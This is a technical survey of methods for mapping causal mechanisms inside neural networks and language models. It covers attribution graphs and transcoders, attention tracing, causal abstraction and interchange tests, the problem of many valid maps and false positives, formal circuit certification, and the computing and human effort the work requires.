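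Longer chains are less reliable. When the researchers made the same change to the substitute and to the model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The mismatch grew with each further layer. The effects differed even more in size than in direction, and larger transcoders matched the model's effects no better and in some respects slightly worse. So adding features improves the substitute's predictions of the next token without making its mechanism more like the model's.

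The case studies passed their tests partly because the tests were coarse. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features, often strongly, and checked whether other groups became more or less active. A graph also gives much finer predictions about the effect of any one feature on any other, and most of these are untested.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission from attribution graphs is attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. The graph correctly traces this answer mainly to features on option B, including the letter itself. But the model picked out 1945 by attending to the right option, and the graph doesn't explain why it attended there because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

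Error terms can also hide a mechanism. In one example, a user asked for malware in a sentence with jumbled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. The features behind the refusal were visible, but almost every node on the jumbled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace how the model had understood the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This gap is worrying for anyone using the graphs to study attacks, because attackers often write unusual prompts.

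A feature can also matter because it is inactive. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, so the model answers "Basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan. An ordinary graph includes only active features, so a graph of that answer would omit the "can't answer" features, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had stayed active.

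The researchers found this by comparing the two prompts. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a sport. The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. However, activating the "unknown name" features on the question about Jordan did not make the model refuse.

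Finally, graphs of single answers are hard to combine into a map of a general behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all twelve. They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower features. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with no nodes in common. The researchers did manage to map addition in general, by including only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the arrows in that map made sense.

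### Explaining where the model attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. A head's attention score compares the query from one token with the key from another. If the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

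Here i indexes the features at the query token and j those at the key token, a is a feature's activation, v is its direction, and W_QK is one of the head's matrices. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations made the head attend.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each arrow. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. This gave up the exact linearity of the original graphs, because the arrows now pass through the MLPs, which the original graphs replaced.

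On the multiple-choice question, the new graphs, which included attention, showed that certain heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. The researchers still could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from the question.

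In another example, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Holding attention patterns fixed would have hidden this mechanism, because the two answers differed in which heads were attending.

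The method still explains only part of attention. When a head attends more to one token, it has less attention left for the others, so a full explanation of why it attends to that token must include why it attends less to the rest. Kamath and colleagues can find these reasons by hand but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

### Open tools and later versions

Other groups have since made the method available for open models. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents the circuit-tracer library, which computes and prunes the graphs and runs interventions. Users can suppress or strengthen features of Google's Gemma-2 2B on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders, a harder task than computing a graph with a trained one.

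Several projects address attention. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs with more interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs, which have separate nodes for attention, for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention heads use fewer connections, then draws graphs of the result. Such a graph may be easier to read, but it describes the retrained model and not necessarily the original.

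ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, analyzes the original model rather than a substitute that might work differently. It uses one forward pass to identify the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to automate the grouping of features, which Ameisen and colleagues had to do by hand. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graph to trace a probe's reading instead of an output token, which could show how a model comes to represent a concept that never appears in its output.

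The method has also spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as words, using a separate transcoder for each layer and relying on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images, and compares features chosen from an attribution graph with features that merely tend to be active together. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the features from the graph were better at overriding the model's usual colour for an object and less likely to destroy the object. They still destroyed about a third of the objects, so the graph did not isolate colour from everything else.

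Attribution graphs don't require cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues note that the later steps also work with ordinary transcoders or neurons, although neurons gave worse graphs in their tests. Arora and colleagues' map of the Dallas question, made from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, supports the claim that neurons can be used.

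## How to test whether a map is true of the model

Many slightly wrong maps would pass the coarse tests that researchers applied to attribution graphs. In a stricter test, the researcher uses the map to predict the model's exact answer after an intervention, then carries out the intervention and compares the model's answer with the prediction.

Causal abstraction states formally what has to match. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as

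τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed model, such as a neural network, and H is the simple causal model behind the map. The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, and ω translates it into an intervention on the simple model. Running the altered network produces activations, which τ translates into values of the simple model's variables. The condition holds if, for every intervention ω covers, these values match those produced by running the simple model under the translated intervention.

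### A network that adds three numbers

The usual test of this condition is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on a different input. In a neural network, this is activation patching. The researcher also makes the matching swap in the simple causal model, which then predicts a specific answer.

The Stanford AI Lab blog illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a sum, S1, keeps the third number separately as w, and then adds S1 and w. On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the answer is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the answer is 15. If we run the causal model on the first input but replace S1 with its value from the second, it gives 9 + 5 = 14.

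Suppose the researcher suspects that L3 carries S1. To test this, the researcher saves L3's activation on [4, 5, 6], inserts it while the network processes [1, 3, 5], and checks whether the network answers 14. If L3 had a different role, the network would usually give a different answer, assuming the rest of the network supplies whatever L3 does not.

| What L3 contributes to the sum | Answer after the swap |
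|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The second and third numbers | 12 |
| The first and third numbers | 13 |
| The first and second numbers (the hypothesis) | 14 |
| All three numbers | 15 |

An answer of 12 would fit two different roles, so one pair of inputs is not always enough. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. A network can have perfect accuracy on the ordinary task but score lower on this measure, which means that it gets the right answers in some way other than the one the causal model describes. The score also needs a baseline, since guessing gives about 50% on a yes-or-no task.

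### Searching for a variable spread over many neurons

In a real network, S1 may not be in any single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations

a = 0.6 S1 − 0.8 w

b = 0.8 S1 + 0.6 w

and the output is 1.4b − 0.2a, which always equals S1 + w. With the same two inputs as before, swapping a alone gives 8.56 and swapping b alone gives 15.44. The combination 0.6a + 0.8b equals S1, however, and −0.8a + 0.6b equals w. Swapping the first combination while holding the second fixed gives 14.

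Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which in outline has four steps:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to assign to each variable of the causal model.
2. Rotate the layer's activations, swap the assigned coordinates between two inputs, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
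3. Compare the network's output with the causal model's output after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer.
4. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

The network's own weights do not change. The search finds where a proposed algorithm might be, but somebody still has to propose the algorithm.

### Harmless swaps and isolated circuits

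Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only swaps that should not affect the answer if the map is true. In the adding network, it could replace L3's activation on [1, 3, 5] with the one from [2, 2, 6], since the first two numbers add to 4 in both. If L1 carries the third number, its activation could come from any input that ends in 5. L2 has no role in the map, so its activation could come from any input. After all three swaps, the network should still answer 9.

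Scrubbing can expose something the map has left out. If L2 did contribute to the sum, scrambling L2 would reveal it, but swapping L3 alone might never do so. A map that draws too many distinctions allows very few swaps, so it passes scrubbing easily. The interchange test is better at catching this error because it requires the answer to change by the right amount.

Researchers who look for circuits more often measure how well the circuit works alone, with everything else ablated. Rai and colleagues use a common formula for this kind of faithfulness:

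f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is an output measure such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, including the circuit. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone, the score is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A score above 1 means the circuit alone does better than the whole model.

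This score shows whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour. It does not test claims about what the parts compute, so a circuit would score the same even if every label were wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether removing the circuit makes the behaviour disappear, and what share of the model's connections the circuit contains.

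A seemingly minor choice about which connections to keep can distort a circuit's score. Many researchers keep all of a unit's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. In one study, this raised the accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Much of those circuits' accuracy therefore came from connections the search had not selected.

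### Small networks with thousands of valid maps

A map that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for other passing maps in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

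The researchers first worked from the network towards an algorithm. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 as logic gates, such as AND or OR, without contradicting the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. For each one, they searched the network for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps and applied the interchange test. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and the search found 159 ways of placing them in the network.

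Bigger networks had more valid maps. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since a perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, ignoring noise, so tests have few chances to tell two algorithms apart. This is a better reason to hope that other models have fewer valid maps. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of valid maps fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses each of its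 parts for far more tasks, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one valid map.

Whether rival maps matter depends on what the map is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to control a network's output could likewise use any map that works. But two maps that agree on every test so far may disagree about the next input, and then it matters which one is true.

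### When the translation does the work

Distributed alignment search, in its usual form, translates activations into variables by rotating them. The definition of causal abstraction allows many other translations, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this makes the unrestricted definition empty. If any reversible translation of a layer's activations is acceptable, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it, for all swaps between real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

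- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, although the third can fail in theory. The second and third suggest why the theorem is true. A layer's activations identify the input, so a translation can in effect look up the input and return the value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the translation can set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm requires. The translation is then carrying out the algorithm itself, and the network may reach its answers in an entirely different way.

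Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such translations, because a proof that one exists does not show that anyone could find it. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and used the names task from the study of GPT-2 small. Their algorithm's one inner variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task.

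With the flexible translation, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer translation gave near-perfect accuracy at every step, including the start. An untrained model cannot do the task, so it cannot be running this algorithm, and the translation must have supplied the missing computation.

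Flexible translations sometimes failed. On a task about matching pairs, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation network was too small. A translation trained on one set of names also had low accuracy on another set, so it had not found a general rule for names.

### Would linear translations be enough?

Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, blocks the theorem, and this restriction has some independent support. Later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction, and researchers have found such directions for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly. In the experiment on names, the linear translation was nearly perfectly accurate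 only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues reply that the test then depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If a network stores a variable in a nonlinear form, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly reject a true map. Csordás and colleagues found such a form in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Researchers have not agreed on how much complexity to allow, and those who used probes argued over the same question for years without settling it.

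Linear translations can also let a false map pass. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a = x + y + z and b = x + y − z, and the network outputs a and ignores b. A map in which the network adds x and y in this layer and z later is false, because a already contains the full sum and nothing later in the network uses x + y. But a + b is always twice x + y, so a rotation can isolate it. On [1, 3, 5], a is 9 and b is −1. Swapping in the value of a + b from [4, 5, 6], while holding a − b fixed, changes a to 14, which matches the map's prediction of 4 + 5 + 5. The prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, so the map passes perfectly.

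Makelov and colleagues raised a similar objection to distributed alignment search in 2023, arguing that its swaps can activate pathways that are normally dormant. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't establish which steps the model takes when nobody intervenes. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these translations too can learn part of the task.

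Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some translation makes the two match, but they deny that every such match explains much. In their view, a useful match should also predict what the network does on inputs outside the original test. For example, if a model really compares a price with two limits, a map of that comparison should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

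Testing the map on new cases seems the best available answer. A translation that is really a lookup table should fail on them, as the flexible translation did on new names. But this test does not catch every false map, because the map of the network with an ignored neuron would hold for any three numbers.

### Two ways to miscount mechanisms

Circuits in larger models raise the same problem of multiple maps. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the model should write "D". The researchers built four sets of prompts from words of different frequency, plus a control set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

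Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four biggest models, and circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. These differences seemed to show that the models handled rare and common words differently. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, however, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Repeating the search on the same kind of prompt therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did.

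To test what the differences did, the researchers then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core common to all bands. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models' internal representations were interchangeable between bands. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same pattern.

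The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found both mechanisms. So different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, and a list of connections from a single search is a poor description of how a model works. The result is mildly reassuring, because thousands of circuits could fit a model and still agree about the computation at a coarser level. However, the study did not examine individual features or token positions, where the models might still treat rare words differently.

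Rai and colleagues found the opposite error, in which one circuit hides several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an "entity binding" task, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model outputs the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected the top 5% of connections for each task separately and for the mixture, then scored each circuit with the faithfulness formula given earlier.

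| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as each specialised one, so a researcher could not tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

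The same can happen within what people consider a single task. The varied sentences about names were part of a larger comparison of four tasks and three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

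When only one circuit in a pair works on the other's prompts, it may contain the other circuit, so the 86 pairs are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the 7. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that still need to be tested by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts.

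### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis included a very large number of comparisons and didn't correct for how many there were, so some correlations were bound to look significant by chance.

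*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a more serious form of the same problem. It uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In one simple example, a language model with random weights processes 300 film reviews, and a probe trained on its activations predicts better than chance whether a review is positive. The model has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in the review, so the probe can learn to predict sentiment from them.

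Causal methods can also produce false positives. Sutter and colleagues found a perfect match with untrained Pythia models, and Méloux and colleagues found explanations that fit random networks. Intervening on a model does not by itself prevent such results, because a flexible enough search can find interventions that produce almost any desired pattern. The paper attributes much of the trouble with causal methods to overdetermination, where a network has several pathways that are each sufficient to produce an output, so a researcher can choose among several explanations.

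The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on other systems and check whether the result is better on the model being mapped. Suppose a map reaches 95% interchange intervention accuracy on a trained network. That is strong evidence for the map if the same method reaches 50% on an untrained copy, but almost none if it reaches 93%. By this standard, the linear translation for the names task in the fully trained Pythia model has some support, and the eight-layer translation has none.

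An untrained copy is one possible comparison. A researcher can also reset a single block of the network, apply a random rotation to one layer's activations, or use a copy from partway through training. A partly trained copy can show whether a supposed mechanism appeared before the model could do the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar for a method to do better on a trained network than on a random one. A method can do much better on the trained network and still fit several incompatible maps to it. The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat a map as a statistical estimate. They would state in advance which questions the map should answer, which kinds of map they will consider and how they will measure errors, and then report how uncertain the result is. More targeted interventions can help where a network has redundant pathways, and limiting a map's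 complexity can help where many maps fit the same data.

### Circuits with guarantees

All of these tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may fail on an input nobody tried. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a method for proving that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the whole network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. The method can also prove that the circuit's output stays close for every value that the removed parts could take on inputs in such a region. Researchers then don't have to make an arbitrary choice about whether to replace the removed parts with zeros, averages or values from another input.

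To obtain the proof, the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the original network and feed both the same input. They give the combined network to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. The search removes one part at a time and restores it if the verifier can no longer certify the result.

They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs on four standard image benchmarks. The circuits are made of neurons for MNIST and, for the other three, of convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns.

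| Benchmark | Average size, sampled and certified | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16 and 19 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13 and 16 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 29 and 30 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 6 and 7 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

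The sampled searches took less than a second, but most of their circuits failed on some input in the region. The certified circuits all held and were only slightly larger. When the researchers varied the values of the removed parts instead of the input, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by ablating with zeros or averages held.

More than one circuit can have a guarantee of this kind. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six units whose outputs the network combines by XOR. The first unit outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The whole network outputs x₂. Both the first unit alone and the second and fourth together match the network on every input, and removing a unit from either circuit would break the match. The two-unit circuit is larger, but size does not determine which circuit a person should call the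 mechanism.

The method also certifies only that the circuit and the network give similar outputs, so the labels on the parts still need an interchange test. The verifier limits which networks the method can handle. The experiments covered small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and even the largest circuits averaged only about 66 filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, and they did not test the method on a language model.

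## What a map costs in computing and human work

Drawing a causal map from inside a model takes time and money at four stages: preparing the units, running interventions to find the arrows, reading the result and checking it. Some of this work is needed only once for each version of a model, and some is needed again for every new map.

| Part of the work | Main expense | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
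| Preparing units | Training a transcoder or autoencoder | With each version of the model |
| Finding the arrows | Forward and backward passes | With each behaviour or output |
| Reading the result | People's time, or calls to an AI model | With each map, although labels for units can be reused |
| Checking it | More passes, and people's time to design tests | With each map |

Researchers publish running times far more often than working hours, so the computing a map requires is easier to estimate than the human work. Judging by the available figures, though, reading the maps is probably the largest demand on anyone who needs many of them.

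### Counting passes

The most direct search runs a separate forward pass to test each connection on each prompt. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, so testing them all on 200 prompts takes about 6.4 million forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many connections there are. A backward pass takes at most about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 200 prompts take about as much computation as 800 forward passes, roughly 8,000 times less than testing every connection separately.

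The gap widens in larger models. ACDC tests each connection once, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of units. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million connections. Syed and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of units.

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their designs, so this estimate uses a hypothetical example of a current large model. It has 100 billion parameters and 100 layers, each with 100 attention heads and an MLP. If each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, as in the figure for GPT-2 small, the model has about 150 million connections.

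| Model | Connections | Testing each one on 200 prompts | Attribution patching on 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 6.4 million forward passes | 400 forward and 200 backward passes |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.87 million | 775 million forward passes | 400 forward and 200 backward passes |
| Imagined large model | 150 million | 30 billion forward passes | 400 forward and 200 backward passes |

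A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 10 trillion operations for the imagined model on a 50-token prompt. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at half its peak speed. At that speed, testing every connection on 200 prompts would take one H100 about 166,000 hours, and attribution patching would take 16 seconds.

Real programs are slower than this arithmetic suggests, especially on small models. By the same arithmetic, testing every connection in GPT-2 small on 200 prompts from the names task should take a few minutes on one H100, but *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that ACDC took more than five hours.

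| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Divergence from the model, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5 h 13 min | 11 h 19 min | Not run | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 43 s | 3 h 24 min | 3.47 |
| Edge pruning | 46 min | 49 min | 51 min | 0.25 |

ACDC would take about four months to process 100,000 prompts at the speed it reached on 400. Edge pruning takes nearly the same time regardless of the number of prompts because it trains for a fixed number of steps.

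The last column measures how far each circuit's predictions are from the model's, with 0 being a perfect match. Picking one of the two names at random scores 0.69. Each search removed about 96.6% of the model's connections, and the fastest one produced by far the worst circuit. Using it saves a researcher five hours but may produce a useless circuit.

Better searches take a lot of computing in larger models. Each edge pruning run on CodeLlama-13B used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or 1,120 H100 hours. The two circuits published for that model account for less than half of the project's estimated 5,000 GPU hours, and other experiments used the rest.

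Memory can also be a limit. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), edge attribution patching was the fastest method compared, but it needed over ten times as much memory as the paper's own method because it loaded the whole dataset as a single batch. The paper's method, which searches for units before connections, finished in under six minutes, while edge pruning took close to 50.

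An attribution graph takes more passes than attribution patching because it needs the effects on every feature, not only on one output. Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass for each feature whose inputs they want. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, so a full graph of a 50-token prompt would need nearly 12,000 backward passes. For the imagined large model, that many passes would take about eight minutes of H100 time. The researchers sometimes reduce the number by starting at the output and working back through the most influential features first.

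### Training the units

Maps made of learned features require a second model, and training it takes more computing than any other step in most projects. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models. H100 rental prices vary, so the dollar figures here use an illustrative $3 an hour.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
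| Tokens of training text | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours at half of peak speed | 210 | 3,844 |
| Rental at $3 an hour | $630 | $11,500 |

The second transcoder takes 18 times as much computing to train as the first because several increases multiply. It has 2.5 times as many features and was trained on three times as much text, and the model it imitates is about 1.6 times as wide and 1.6 times as deep. Depth adds to the computing because each feature also writes to every later layer.

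These amounts are small compared with the computation used to train the models. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token. On that estimate, each transcoder would take between 1% and 2% of the computation used to train its model, not counting the larger model that Google used as a teacher.

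Actual runs can be less efficient than the estimates. *CLT-Forge* reports that training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 H100 hours. That is two-thirds of the estimate for Gemma 2 2B, although the model is half the size and the run used less than a third as much text. The trained transcoder left about a quarter of the variation in its targets unexplained.

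Ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, need much less computing per feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations for a set covering every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 32,000 features per layer. That is about 12 H100 hours at the efficiency Ameisen and colleagues assume. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five such sets for Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched or outperformed ordinary ones with the same training compute, because they needed fewer features.

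Large public collections take far more computation and storage than one transcoder because they cover many layers, sizes and settings. The first Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders, took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, and its activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk (Google DeepMind, 2024). Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much. Its autoencoders and transcoders together have more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

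Even this project trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of parameters in such a transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*. Their software skipped calculations for inactive features, which kept the arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of layers, but they still had to split the parameters across many chips. They also started each multi-layer model from already trained single-layer ones to shorten the training.

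Mapping the largest models would cost much more. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's width and depth, but if they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation would give about 120,000 H100 hours, or $370,000. That would be easily affordable for a leading developer but not for most university groups.

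Maps drawn in neurons avoid this expense, and the main cost left before reading is describing what the neurons do.

### Hours of reading

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reports that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. This is a rough estimate, not a measured average.

Mapping 1,000 outputs at three hours each would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a quarter of their attempts succeeded. At that rate, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each useful map would take 12 hours, and 1,000 would take 12,000 hours.

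Reading graphs soon costs more than the computing. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, three hours of reading a graph cost $150, while the eight minutes of H100 time for the imagined model's graph cost about 40 cents. After 77 graphs, the reading would have cost more than the $11,500 transcoder for Gemma 2 9B.

Long answers take more work to explain because each attribution graph covers a single token. At three hours per graph, reading one for every token of a 400-token reply would take 1,200 hours. In practice, researchers choose a few tokens that matter, but they need some idea of where to look. Anthropic acknowledged that mapping the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning would require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

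The automated search method ACDC automates only the patching, so researchers still have to work out what each part of the circuit does, and they often repeat the search with different prompts or units. Edge pruning, another automated method, reduced 3.87 million connections in CodeLlama-13B to 1,041 for one way of prompting the model, and the researchers examined only a small region of that circuit by hand.

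Published timings can leave out human work. Yin and colleagues report that CircuitLasso selected the features behind a prediction in Gemma-2-9B in 107 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features and deciding which ones carried information about gender.

Software can also prepare evidence for the reader, and the computing time depends on how many units it covers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that first saves transcoder activations on 24 million tokens, which takes about five hours on one A100 GPU. Analysing what activates 1,000 features then takes about eight more hours, and analysing how those features affect 15 possible next tokens takes another 12.

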